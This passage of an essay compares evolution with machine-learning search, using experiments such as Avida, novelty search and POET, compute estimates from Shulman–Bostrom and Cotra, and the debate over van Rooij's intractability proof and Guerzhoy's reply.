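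| Functions that earned a reward | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 124 of 360 |
| EQU alone | 0 of 50 |

Populations rewarded only for EQU failed to evolve it, even though they tried more variants on average (21.5 million) than populations rewarded for every function (12.2 million). No particular simple function was essential, since EQU evolved at least once under each of the 36 combinations that left out the rewards for one or two simple functions.

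The researchers could also trace every ancestor of a successful program. In one population, EQU appeared after 111 steps at which an offspring differed from its parent. Of these, 45 raised fitness, 48 left it unchanged and 18 lowered it. The mutation just before EQU destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation, the program could no longer perform EQU. The first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them would have destroyed the ability. Someone who saw only the finished program might have thought it couldn't have evolved gradually.

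Lenski and colleagues expected the complaint that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding useful steps. They answered that evolutionary theory requires such steps, and that EQU never evolved without rewards for them. This is a fair defence of evolutionary theory. For AI, though, it matters that people chose the nine rewards and made them larger for harder tasks. The successful populations had more explicit rewards than the failed ones, so the experiment is evidence against rewarding only the final goal, not against objectives in general.

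Next-token prediction resembles the version with many rewards, because a model can lower its loss a little by getting better at spelling, grammar, facts or arithmetic. A reward for a complete mathematical proof is more like the version that rewarded EQU alone, at least for a model that can't yet prove anything.

### Novelty search

Sometimes an objective rewards the wrong intermediate steps. Lehman and Stanley call such an objective deceptive. They evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The ordinary version of the search bred networks whose robots finished close to the exit, measured in a straight line. The mazes had dead ends near the exit, so a robot stuck in one could score better than a robot halfway along the correct route.

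Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the exit. It favours a network whose robot finishes somewhere that earlier robots did not. The novelty score is the average distance to the k nearest finishing points on record:

ρ(x) = (1/k) [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here x is the new finishing point and μ₁ to μₖ are its nearest neighbours. If k is 3 and the distances are 2, 4 and 6, the score is 4. Once many robots have finished in a dead end, another robot that finishes there scores almost nothing. For comparison, Lehman and Stanley also ran the same evolutionary algorithm with parents chosen at random.

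| Maze | Novelty | Closeness to the exit | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tested |

In the hard maze, selecting for the objective worked no better than choosing parents at random. But novelty search did hardly any better once the robots could leave the maze, because the open space outside gave them endless new places to stop. Novelty search also benefited from a human decision to define behaviour by where the robot finished. When Lehman and Stanley defined it by the robot's distance from the exit instead, only 11 of 40 runs solved the hard maze.

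A better objective, such as the remaining distance along the corridors, would have led the robots straight out. But only someone who already knows the route can calculate that distance, and nobody knows the steps that lead to intelligence.

Natural selection also differs from novelty search, since most new variants leave fewer offspring and disappear. Lehman and Stanley think evolution accumulates novelty passively, and they cite biologists such as Stephen Jay Gould, who doubted that selection drives the growth of complexity. They acknowledge that most researchers on open-ended evolution expect such evolution to keep producing useful traits, which is a stricter requirement than novelty.

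An objective that is deceptive for one search method may be harmless for another. *Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues) describes a website where people bred pictures by picking the ones they liked. Each picture was generated by a small neural network. Woolley and Stanley (2011) report in *On The Deleterious Effects Of A Priori Objectives On Evolution And Representation* that the evolutionary algorithm failed to reproduce such a picture when it was made the explicit target. But Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) note in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* that gradient descent on a network of fixed design reproduces these pictures well.

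Gradient descent may reach its target and still leave a network's internals untidy. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared a network that people had bred to draw a skull with one that gradient descent had trained to draw the same skull. The bred network had much tidier internals, with separate parts for separate features, and changing its weights varied the picture in more meaningful ways. They suspect that large models are untidy in the same way and that this limits their creativity and further learning. This is a guess based on toy networks that each draw one picture, and they don't claim that breeding is the better method.

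### POET and its successors

Researchers call a process open-ended if it keeps producing new and more complex things without a fixed end point, though according to *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026), no rigorous definition exists. Wang and colleagues built POET, a system in which the problems change along with the solutions. A simulated two-legged walker has to cross a course with gaps, stumps, steps and rough ground. Each course has its own neural network to control the walker, and evolution strategies improve that network.

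When a walker scores at least 200 on its course, the program may create altered copies of the course. It keeps a copy only if the walker scores between 50 and 300 there, which excludes courses that are too hard or too easy. Periodically, it also tries each network on the other courses and replaces a course's current network with any that does better there.

Wang and colleagues took courses that POET had created and solved, and trained new networks directly on them with the same evolution strategies. The best of five attempts scored 17.9 on wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on high stumps, where success required 230. Walkers lost 100 points for falling, so they learned to move forward and then freeze in front of an obstacle. Even training on a series of gradually harder courses leading to the target, with as much computation as POET had used, often worked only for the easiest targets.

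The comparison favours POET somewhat, because the test courses were ones it had already solved. Direct training may be able to solve other courses that POET would never reach. People also fixed the kinds of obstacle in advance, so POET could make a gap wider but couldn't create a new kind of obstacle. *Enhanced POET* (2020) acknowledges that the original still had difficulty balancing creativity with optimisation.

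Dai, Meinardus and colleagues (2026) applied similar ideas to language models in *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*. They bred models by blending the weights of two parents and adding noise, while another language model wrote new tasks for them. They scored each group by the share of test questions that at least one of its models answered correctly. Groups of eight bred models beat a single larger model by 10.19% on average, but the larger model got only one try per question. A fairer comparison gave eight tries to one ordinary model of the same size as the bred models. The groups' advantage was then 2.04%, and they did slightly worse in one of the four model families.

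*Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (Fan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains for models that operate a computer by typing commands. The system makes existing tasks harder by adding steps, changing the situation or requiring a rarer skill. A model moves on to a harder task when it succeeds in more than six of eight attempts. After 200 steps of reinforcement learning, two Qwen models scored 14.4 and 18.0 percentage points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a separate set of test tasks. Unlike POET, the system doesn't use the failures of the model being trained to decide which tasks to create next.

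### Selective breeding as the comparison

Engineers add guidance at almost every stage. They design the network, select the data, decide what earns a reward and throw away runs that go badly. Fan and colleagues started with 47,678 publicly available tasks and kept 127 after checking their quality and difficulty, then added newly written ones to make a pool of 500. A reference solution had to pass each task's tests, and an empty solution had to fail them. People reviewed the altered tasks during development and turned the faults they found into new automatic checks. Dai and colleagues discarded models that wrote gibberish and tasks that no model could solve. Even in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), where a coding agent rewrites its own code, people set fixed rules for choosing which earlier version to modify next.

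Training a machine learning model looks more like breeding than natural selection. A sheepdog breeder has a purpose and can plan ahead, though inheritance involves no foresight. The breeder decides which dogs have puppies and what work they practise, and stops breeding from a line that bites sheep, without needing to know which genes are responsible. Engineers can also produce a useful model without knowing what its individual weights do. Both can change their criteria when they dislike the result, and both get unintended side effects. For example, breeding dogs for flat faces has also produced dogs that struggle to breathe.

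The breeder's judgment can matter a lot. Earle and colleagues repeated the Picbreeder experiment with AI models in place of the human visitors and found the resulting collection less diverse and less evocative than the human one. One lineage bred by humans went from a face to an eye to a frog to a car, while the AI models mostly took smaller steps.

But breeding is a better analogy for the choices made between training runs than for what happens within one. During a run, the program makes a huge number of updates that no person looks at. Each update uses a slope for every weight, whereas a breeder can only accept or reject a whole animal. Breeders also start with animals that can already see, learn and remember. Their success shows how quickly guided selection can reshape a mind, but we need the example of natural selection to show that a mindless process can produce one.

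### Whether guidance makes the search easier

Chalmers supports his second premise by arguing that people have forethought and evolution had none. This is an a fortiori argument, meaning one that goes from a harder case to an easier one.

The lock with twenty switches shows both the appeal of this argument and its weakness. Accurate feedback on each flip reduced about a million tries to about sixty. Suppose the feedback is wrong about two switches, so that it reports an improvement whenever one of them moves to the wrong position. If both start in the wrong position, someone who undoes every apparent mistake will never open the lock, because they'll always flip one of the two back before trying the other. Someone who ignores the feedback and sets all the switches at random on each try still needs only about a million tries.

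So the argument holds when changes that improve the measure also tend to bring the search closer to intelligence. It can fail when the search can improve the measure in some other way, as when POET's directly trained walkers avoided the penalty for falling by standing still. It can also fail when the measure gives no credit until the ability is nearly complete. Avida had this problem when only EQU was rewarded, because a program had to perform EQU to earn the reward.

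The two main stages of language-model training have opposite weaknesses. Next-token prediction gives credit for small improvements from the start, but a model can get much of that credit by learning grammar and stock phrases. A good test of a program or a proof is harder to pass that way, but an untrained model almost never passes it. Training on prediction first makes the model good enough to pass sometimes, as it did with the web agents that Karpathy described. This is a reason to think current guidance points at least partly in the right direction, and the gains that Fan and colleagues found on separate test tasks support that view.

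A defender of the a fortiori argument can add that people can change a measure that misleads them. An engineer who sees a walker freeze can lower the penalty for falling, reward novelty, or build a world with no goal except survival. If every cleverer method failed, engineers could fall back on something like evolution's. This is a good reply, but it assumes that engineers would notice the failure, which is much harder when a system's test scores keep rising than when a walker stands still.

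Engineers may also have less of an advantage over evolution than the word "unguided" suggests. In *Could evolution be smarter than we thought?*, Watson argues from computer models that past selection changes which variations arise later. If an animal's legs vary in length independently, growing taller takes several mutations, and animals with uneven legs may do worse. If earlier selection has linked the legs, a single mutation can lengthen them all. Evolution could get better at evolving in this way, without any foresight, and engineers who resorted to its method would have to reproduce that improvement or search for longer.

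## Time and computation

Natural selection had billions of years and a planet full of living things, while a company trains a model in a few months. Many people therefore doubt that training could come close to what evolution achieved. This objection matters for the feasibility claim, which is about the resources people have, but not for the possibility claim, which would hold however long the process took.

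It is better to compare evolution and machine learning by how many trials each made, how much information each trial provided, and how many operations (single additions or multiplications) the whole search would require on a computer. Years and months are the wrong units because the time per trial varies so much. An elephant takes about a decade to have its first calf, and selection among elephants can go no faster than that, while a computer can score a small network thousands of times in a second. A search that makes a million trials in an afternoon has made as many as one that takes a million years to do so.

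### Trials and information

Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by the computer scientist Eric Baum that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have lived on Earth. Training a model involves far fewer trials. Llama 3 learned from 15 trillion tokens, which is 1.5 × 10¹³ predictions. If each batch contained 15 million tokens, the model's weights changed a million times.

But Baum argued that even 10⁴⁰ creatures are far too few for brute-force search. A piece of DNA just 70 letters long has 4⁷⁰ possible sequences, about 10⁴², and the human genome has 3.1 billion letters, so evolution must have built on partial successes. Most of those creatures also had no brain for selection to improve. About 5 × 10³⁰ bacteria and similar cells are alive today, compared with 10¹⁹ insects.

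The information from each trial can be measured in bits, where one bit rules out half the possibilities. *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* gives the example of two parents who have 16 children, of whom only two survive to breed. Keeping two out of 16 means halving the group three times, so selection provides at most three bits in that generation. The true figure is lower, because some children die by accident and some selection only removes new harmful mutations.

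The physicist David MacKay calculated how fast a population can store this information in its genes. In his model, a genome has G sites, each either good or bad, and fitness depends on the number of good ones. The population gains at most about one bit per generation without sex, but can gain on the order of √G bits per generation with it.

The square root arises because the number of good sites in a genome varies like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. Suppose a genome has G = 100 million sites, each with an even chance of being good. The number of good sites then varies between individuals with a standard deviation of ½√G, or 5,000. If only the fitter half breeds, the parents have about 4,000 more good sites than the average individual, and their children inherit this advantage on average. Sex mixes the parents' genes into new combinations, so the children differ enough for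 selection to work again. Without sex, the descendants of the best individual take over, and further progress depends on new mutations.

MacKay's larger bound, for sexual populations, requires every site to add to fitness independently, but real genes often depend on one another. Selection on the brain may also be weak if most deaths have other causes, and the genes that shape it could then gain only a small fraction of a bit per generation. People and chimpanzees separated roughly six million years ago, or 300,000 generations at 20 years each. At one bit per generation, selection could have added less than 40 kilobytes of information since then. MacKay's bound allows thousands of times more. The last step to human intelligence could have been small under these limits, but they don't prove that it was.

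A gradient can't contain more information about the world than the batch of text it comes from, even though a model with 70 billion weights gets 70 billion numbers at every step. A token of Llama 3's text provides at most 17 bits, so a batch of 15 million tokens provides at most 255 million bits. A half-trained model gets much less because it can already guess many of the tokens. If it gave the right token a probability of 50%, seeing that token provides one bit. Some of the remaining information is also useless, such as which of two synonyms a writer chose. Even so, one batch can easily provide millions of bits, while a generation of selection provides a few bits or, on MacKay's most generous assumptions, thousands.

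This advantage mostly disappears when a model learns from a reward for passing or failing. Each attempt then provides at most one bit, even if the model wrote thousands of tokens. If the model passes only one time in a hundred, an attempt provides about 0.08 bits on average. As Turing remarked, a pupil can't learn more from rewards and punishments than their number allows. Reinforcement learning of this kind gets about as little information as natural selection does.

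### Shulman and Bostrom's estimate

Shulman and Bostrom asked how fast a computer would have to be to repeat the evolution of intelligence in one year. They left out the evolution of basic cell chemistry, because engineers can run computers on electricity. They counted neurons rather than animals, because a program that scores an animal's intelligence would plausibly have to simulate its brain developing and learning, and that simulation would probably take the most computation.

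1. **Neurons.** There are about 10¹⁹ insects. A fruit fly has 10⁵ neurons, and many smaller insects have only a few thousand. Giving every insect as many as a fruit fly makes 10²⁴ neurons, and a further factor of ten for all other animals makes 10²⁵. People hardly affect the total. Before farming there were fewer than ten million of them, with under 10¹⁸ neurons altogether.
2. **Time.** They allowed a billion years, which is longer than nervous systems have existed. To fit this into one year, the simulation has to run a billion times faster than life.
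3. **Cost per neuron.** A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations for each second of simulated time. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which is electrically realistic, takes 1.2 million. More detailed models cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as that, while models that treat neurons in groups cost 100 to 1,000 times less than the simple one.

The most computationally demanding model gives 10²⁵ × 10⁹ × 10¹⁰, or 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The published range runs from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, but the low end doesn't follow from these inputs. The least demanding model needs about one operation per neuron per second, which gives 10³⁴. Getting 10³¹ would require a thousandth of an operation per neuron per second.

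The fastest supercomputer at the time, Japan's K computer, performed 10¹⁶ operations per second. Ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years, and a century at that rate would bring a machine like K to about 10³¹. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that even a century of progress would not close the gap, which is clearly right if the low end is really 10³⁴.

A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so the published range is 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ operations in total. The corrected low end is 3 × 10⁴¹.

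### Cotra's evolution anchor

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, used a similar total to forecast when AI would transform the world. She compared the computation needed for training with several biological quantities, which she called anchors. The research institute Epoch AI describes her evolution anchor as the computation performed over evolution since the first neurons. She multiplied about 10¹⁶ seconds by 10²⁵ operations per second to get 10⁴¹ operations.

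Cotra's 10²⁵ is a number of operations per second, while Shulman and Bostrom's is a number of neurons. The two estimates nearly agree if each neuron counts as one operation per second. Cotra meant the anchor as an upper bound and thought the computation needed was probably far lower. She gave it only 10% of the weight in her final forecast.

Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, accepts that a search with as much computation as evolution used would have a high chance of producing something as intelligent as people. He objects to the estimate of that computation, which includes the animals' brains but leaves out the world they lived in. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* lists attempts to include that world. Simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule would take 10⁶⁰ operations. A thermodynamic estimate,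 based on the physical limits on how much computation the available energy allows, gives 10⁴⁵. The list also includes up to a million times more computation to allow for the chance that intelligence evolved on Earth through luck.

Shulman and Bostrom had already considered how much computation an environment would need. Evolution took place in the real world, and simulating that world exactly would take an infeasible amount of computation. Robots in the real world would need no simulation, but they might take millions of years to evolve because they couldn't run faster than real time. Still, Shulman and Bostrom doubted that the closest copy of nature would be the best environment for evolving intelligence. A purpose-built environment could reward abstract reasoning instead of quick reflexes. Language models have moved further from copying nature than most people expected in 2012, since the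 environment for their first stage of training is a collection of text.

### The gap today

In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed the training run for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. There may have been larger runs, because companies often don't publish enough information to calculate the total. Epoch AI has had to estimate some models' computation from their test scores.

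A newer run might use about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations. This rough estimate assumes 200,000 H100s, a common AI chip, running for three months at 40% of their top speed, which is about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second per chip. The total is 2.6 times the figure for Grok 4, a small difference compared with the gap to Cotra's anchor. That anchor is 200 trillion times the Grok 4 figure, or about 14 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) larger.

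Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold each year since 2020. At that rate, a training run would reach 10⁴¹ operations in about 20 years. But longer training runs account for about a third of the growth since 2018, according to Epoch AI, and growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. Energy is an even harder limit. An H100 chip uses about 700 watts, and performing 10⁴¹ operations on such chips would take as much energy as Earth absorbs from the Sun in roughly 10,000 years, so engineers who want to match evolution will have to search more efficiently.

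### How much an engineer could save

Shulman and Bostrom list several ways in which evolution wasted effort, if its purpose had been to produce intelligence:

- It mostly selected for other things. For example, animals and their parasites compete endlessly, and much selection goes into immune systems.
- A better brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, so selection often worked against it even where intelligence was useful.
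- In very dangerous places, animals died before learning could repay its cost.
- Weak selection for intelligence meant that each improvement spread slowly, which delayed the improvements that depended on it.
- Populations could get stuck at a design that no small change would improve. An engineer might notice this and change the search, or provide a smoother series of intelligence tests.
- The same lethal mutations kept occurring.
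- Selection made no use of similarities between the effects of different mutations. (Watson's work on how past selection shapes later variation suggests that this is only partly true.)

Shulman and Bostrom thought an engineer could avoid these inefficiencies fairly easily, but they could not say how much computation this would save. The saving might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude "for aught we know". The table applies each possibility to the estimates above.

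| Estimate of evolution's computation | Orders of magnitude above Grok 4 | After saving 5 | After saving 10 | After saving 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10³⁸ (Shulman and Bostrom, published low end) | 11.8 | 6.8 | 1.8 | No gap |
| 10⁴¹ (Cotra) | 14.3 | 9.3 | 4.3 | No gap |
| 10⁴⁵ (thermodynamic approach) | 18.3 | 13.3 | 8.3 | No gap |
| 3 × 10⁵¹ (Shulman and Bostrom, high end) | 24.8 | 19.8 | 14.8 | No gap |

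Current computers have enough power in every row if the saving is 25 orders of magnitude, but fall far short in all of them if it is 5. The estimate therefore can't establish whether machine search for intelligence is feasible. The argument depends on how efficient the search is, and evidence about that has to come from AI itself.

### Why much smaller training runs have worked

Language models now do some work that used to require an expert, with far less computation than evolution used. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, studied security fixes that had not yet reached users and built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. They also report that biologists acknowledge using language models almost as much as specialised AI tools such as AlphaFold. Training is therefore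 long enough to produce at least some expert abilities.

One explanation is that training is a much more efficient search. In the earlier bowl example with a million weights, following the gradient was more than five orders of magnitude more efficient than blind mutation. Engineers also keep finding ways to get more out of each operation. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives this as the reason for counting "effective" computation, which is adjusted for how efficiently people can use it. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 trained on more data than any earlier model, yet people did not judge it markedly better than smaller ones such as GPT-5. Some suspect that it lacked its rivals' improvements in method. If so, the total number of operations is an unreliable way to compare even similar models, and a worse way to compare a model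 with a biosphere.

Another explanation is that the models learn from the results of evolution and human culture, so part of the search happened before training and isn't counted in the 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations per second, a common but very uncertain estimate, then 30 years of thinking takes about 10²⁴ operations. Roughly 10¹¹ people have ever lived, so all human thought would total about 10³⁵. People wrote down only a little of it, but they often recorded the answer without the failed attempts, so a student can learn in an hour a proof that took mathematicians decades to find.

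Evolution's additional computation may also have produced different abilities. Nearly all the neurons in the estimate belonged to insects and other animals that were finding food and avoiding predators. A squirrel also keeps learning throughout its life, which most language models don't. A model may therefore need much less computation to become good at programming than evolution needed to produce a complete animal. If this is the main explanation, the success of language models is weak evidence of how much computation it would take to build a machine that can do everything people can.

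These explanations are compatible, and nobody has measured how much each contributes. Borrowed knowledge probably accounts for a large part, because the models are best at work that people have described at length in writing.

### A child's words and a model's text

Evolution may also be the wrong standard for judging how much computation training needs. On the same estimate of the brain's speed, Grok 4's training used about 500 times as much computation as a person's first 30 years. *Bio Anchors*, a wiki page drawn from Astral Codex Ten, summarises Yudkowsky's view that the right comparison is somewhere between evolution and a human childhood. He expected new methods to make training less like evolution, which finds good designs by chance, and more like childhood, in which an intelligent learner learns as much as it can from its experience. He also thought Moravec's forecasts had failed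 because they ignored the computation needed for training.

Training differs from childhood much more in the amount of language it uses. A child who hears 20,000 words a day, the figure Grimmer used for human ancestors, hears 73 million words by the age of ten, though the number varies severalfold between families. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3 come to about 11 trillion words, or about 150,000 times as many as the child hears.

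The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model. Its text covers law, medicine, programming and many languages, and no ten-year-old knows all that. The child also learns from much more than words. Each optic nerve carries very roughly ten million bits per second, so in ten years of waking life one eye sends the brain about 2 × 10¹⁵ bits. At 17 bits per token, Llama 3's training text contains at most 2.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, so by this measure the child receives more data than the model.

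But most of what the eye sends is repetitive, since a room looks much the same from one second to the next. Children who are blind from birth also learn to speak fluently, so visual data can't be the main reason that children need so few words. Children can ask questions and notice how people react to what they say, which may help them more than the amount of data suggests.

Some of the model's training text may also be making up for the head start that evolution gives a child, as Karpathy suggested. If so, engineers could reduce the amount of text by finding a better starting point or learning rule, but the search for one would itself take computation.

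## Whether learning a human-like mind is intractable

Engineers can close the gap with evolution only by searching much more efficiently than it did. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved that no efficient search can produce a human-like mind by learning from human behaviour. This is the strongest formal objection to the feasibility claim. It doesn't affect the possibility claim, because they grant for the sake of argument that human thinking is a form of computation.

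A problem is intractable if the resources needed to solve it grow so fast with its size that nobody can solve large cases. Suppose one method takes n³ steps on a problem of size n, and another takes 2ⁿ. At n = 10 they take about the same number of steps, 1,000 and 1,024. At n = 100 the first takes a million steps and the second about 10³⁰. A computer performing a billion steps per second would finish the first in a thousandth of a second and the second in about 40 trillion years. Computer scientists call a method efficient if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³.

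Quanta Magazine (2023) uses sudoku to explain the main open question about such problems. Anyone can quickly check a finished sudoku, but finding the solution seems to require trying many possibilities. P is the class of problems that an efficient method can solve, and NP is the class whose solutions an efficient method can check. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP. Most computer scientists believe P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it. The intractability results below depend on this assumption or similar ones.

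### Dr. Ingenia's problem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw samples of human behaviour that contain no errors, each of which pairs a situation s with a behaviour b that a person might show in it. She can use any method of learning, including methods that nobody has invented yet. Her task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program no longer than some limit K that behaves roughly as people do. With probability at least δ(n), the program A that she finds must satisfy

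Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here n is the number of bits needed to describe a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of behaviours a person might show in situation s. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is therefore the success rate of random guessing. The margins δ(n) and ε(n) can shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

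For example, suppose there are four possible behaviours, of which one is human-like, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. If n is 100 and both margins are 1/n, Dr. Ingenia's program has to be right only 26% of the time, and she has to find such a program in only one attempt out of 100. Van Rooij and colleagues set the standard this low because, they reason, if meeting it is intractable, building a convincing copy of a person must be too.

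Their proof is a reduction, which shows that one problem is hard by showing that a solution to it would also solve another problem already known to be hard. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a parent who finds an easy way to turn scheduling problems into map-colouring puzzles. If her child could quickly colour any map with three crayons so that no neighbouring areas matched, she could read her schedule off the coloured map. But scheduling is NP-hard, so colouring maps must be hard too.

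The known hard problem in the 2024 proof is Perfect-vs-Chance. Given samples that each consist of a string of n bits and a one-bit answer, the problem is to find out which of two cases holds, with a guarantee that one of them does. Either some efficient program of limited length predicts the answer perfectly, or no program of that length predicts it noticeably better than a coin toss. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable, although it sounds easy because the two cases are so different.

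Now suppose Dr. Ingenia had an efficient learning method for AI-by-Learning. Anyone could then use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Give the method the samples, with the strings as situations and the one-bit answers as behaviours.
2. Test the program it produces on fresh samples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the program with the best score.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, conclude that a perfect program exists. If not, conclude that no program beats chance.

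If the method succeeds in one run out of 100, 500 runs have a 99.3% chance of including at least one success. A million fresh samples are enough to tell a program that is right 51% of the time from one that is right 50% of the time. The whole procedure is efficient, so it would contradict Hirahara's result. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI-by-Learning has no efficient solution, which they call the Ingenia Theorem.

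They conclude from it that any system built within "the next few decades or so" is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. They say such a system will make large, unavoidable errors, however impressive it seems, and they call such systems "decoys". They apply this to broad abilities such as language and reasoning as well as to whole minds. They don't think engineers could get around this by building the parts separately, because an efficient way to build and assemble the parts would be an efficient way to build the whole.

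Van Rooij restated the argument in 2026, in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*. According to the article, AI systems can't realistically have the general abilities of people because engineers make them in hours, months or years, "not millennia or eons". Evolution did have eons, but if the resources needed really grow exponentially, a few billion years make little difference. Multiplying the available time by a billion adds only about 30 to the largest problem size n that a method with 2ⁿ steps can handle.

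### How evolution could have managed it

The main text of the 2024 paper does not explain how evolution produced minds that are so hard to produce. It cites Rich and colleagues only as an example of how formal models can test claims about what could evolve. Four people wrote that earlier paper, and three of them, including van Rooij, also worked on the 2024 one.

Rich and colleagues start by asking how people manage to choose good actions. A perfectly rational agent would consider every possible plan and pick the best, but just 60 yes-or-no choices give about 10¹⁸ plans. Some theories avoid this problem by supposing that evolution gave people shortcuts, such as simple rules of thumb or specialised programs like those Tooby described. On these theories, thinking is tractable because each shortcut is quick to use.

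Evolution then has to find a good set of shortcuts. Rich and colleagues define the problem this way: given a range of situations, the possible actions and a score for each action in each situation, find a mind of a certain design whose actions score well enough. They prove that this is intractable for all three designs they consider, each of which assumes that evolution supplied some kind of shortcut. Finding a perfectly rational agent is tractable, because "list every plan and choose the best" is a short program, though it takes impractically long to run. Appealing to evolution therefore only moves the intractability from the mind's own reasoning to the process that produced the mind.

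They also reject the idea that evolution escapes such limits because it is random and has no goal. They argue that a random search can't efficiently solve problems that are intractable for every other method, and that adding cultural evolution doesn't help. If they had to bet, they would say that evolution solved only part of the problem and left people able to devise their own strategies. They also suggest that the world may be "friendly", in that it mostly presents problems that can be solved, but they acknowledge that this is not yet an explanation.

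In *Evolvability* (2009), the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a precise model of what selection can achieve. In the model, every set of conditions has an ideal response, and each organism has a rule for responding. Each generation produces a limited number of mutant rules, and selection compares their average performance over a limited number of experiences. A type of rule is evolvable if this process gets close to the ideal while the numbers of generations, mutants and experiences each grow no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

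Some simple rules are not evolvable in this sense but are easy to find for an engineer who knows what kind of rule to look for. Suppose there are 50 switches, each equally likely to be on or off, and the right response depends on whether an odd number of switches in a certain group are on. A mutant that has identified all but one of the switches in the group is right exactly half the time, no better than one that has identified none. Selection therefore can't favor partial progress toward the right group, and there are about 10¹⁵ possible groups. But an engineer who knew the general form of the rule could find the group with simple algebra from little more than 50 examples.

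Artem Kaznatcheev's *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (2019) is about fitness peaks, meaning genotypes that no single mutation would improve. When the value of each gene depends on several others, a fitness landscape can have peaks that no evolutionary process could reach in a reasonable time, including the local peaks that people often assume a population finds quickly. A population on such a landscape can keep getting fitter for an enormous time without reaching a peak. Human intelligence didn't require reaching one, so the result is compatible with evolution having produced it. But the result counts against the assumption that evolved brains must be near the best possible.

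Evolution's success doesn't contradict the Ingenia Theorem either, because evolution never had to solve AI-by-Learning. It had no samples of human behaviour to match, and producing a different intelligent animal would not have counted as a failure. But this defence of van Rooij also applies to engineers. Someone who wants a machine that proves theorems or cures diseases doesn't need it to respond as a person would, so a proof that imitating people is intractable would not show that building intelligence is intractable.

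### Guerzhoy's reply

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy thinks the proof doesn't even cover imitation. He argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that the proof uses the symbol D for two different things. D is the distribution of human behaviour when van Rooij and colleagues introduce Dr. Ingenia's task, but in the reduction it can be any distribution that might appear in Perfect-vs-Chance.

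A learning method that works on human behaviour could fail on those other distributions. It would then be no use for solving Perfect-vs-Chance, so the proof doesn't reach the contradiction it needs. If D means any distribution, the proof works, but it shows only that no efficient method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. In the map-colouring example, a method that works only on human behaviour is like a child who can quickly colour the maps in one book. Her skill would help her parent only if the schedules happened to turn into maps from that book.

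Human behaviour has regularities that a learning method can use. Chess players make legal moves, and the scenes that people respond to contain edges, surfaces and familiar objects. Convolutional networks, for example, are designed to look for the same local patterns everywhere in a picture, which makes them easier to train on photographs. Guerzhoy calls such a built-in preference an inductive bias. A method with the right bias can easily solve some problems that are hopeless for blind search, as in the example of the 50 switches.

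Guerzhoy also points out that the mathematics would be the same if "human-like intelligence" were replaced with "image recognition". The proof would then show that no efficient method can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, but a neural network learned to do so in 2012. The network's five best guesses from 1,000 categories included the right one about 85% of the time, compared with 0.5% for five random guesses.

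The theorem of Van Rooij and colleagues allows success on trivially simple situations, but a photograph of the size that such networks use has about 150,000 colour values, which is not a short description. The narrowness of sorting photographs doesn't set it apart from Perfect-vs-Chance either, because that problem has only two possible answers. Their own definition is also a problem for the claim that existing systems "fail to meet the low standard" of the theorem. A token picked at random from a vocabulary of 128,000 would hardly ever be one that a person might write next, while a language model usually picks a plausible one.

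A better defence would be that human behaviour includes some of the hard cases. People with pen and paper can follow almost any procedure, so a machine might have to learn almost any procedure to imitate them. Guerzhoy replies that the procedures may be much easier to learn if the samples include the intermediate steps. Without those steps, the task can become unfair. For example, nobody could learn to predict messages that someone encrypts with a secret list of random numbers, so a machine that failed to do so would be no less human-like.

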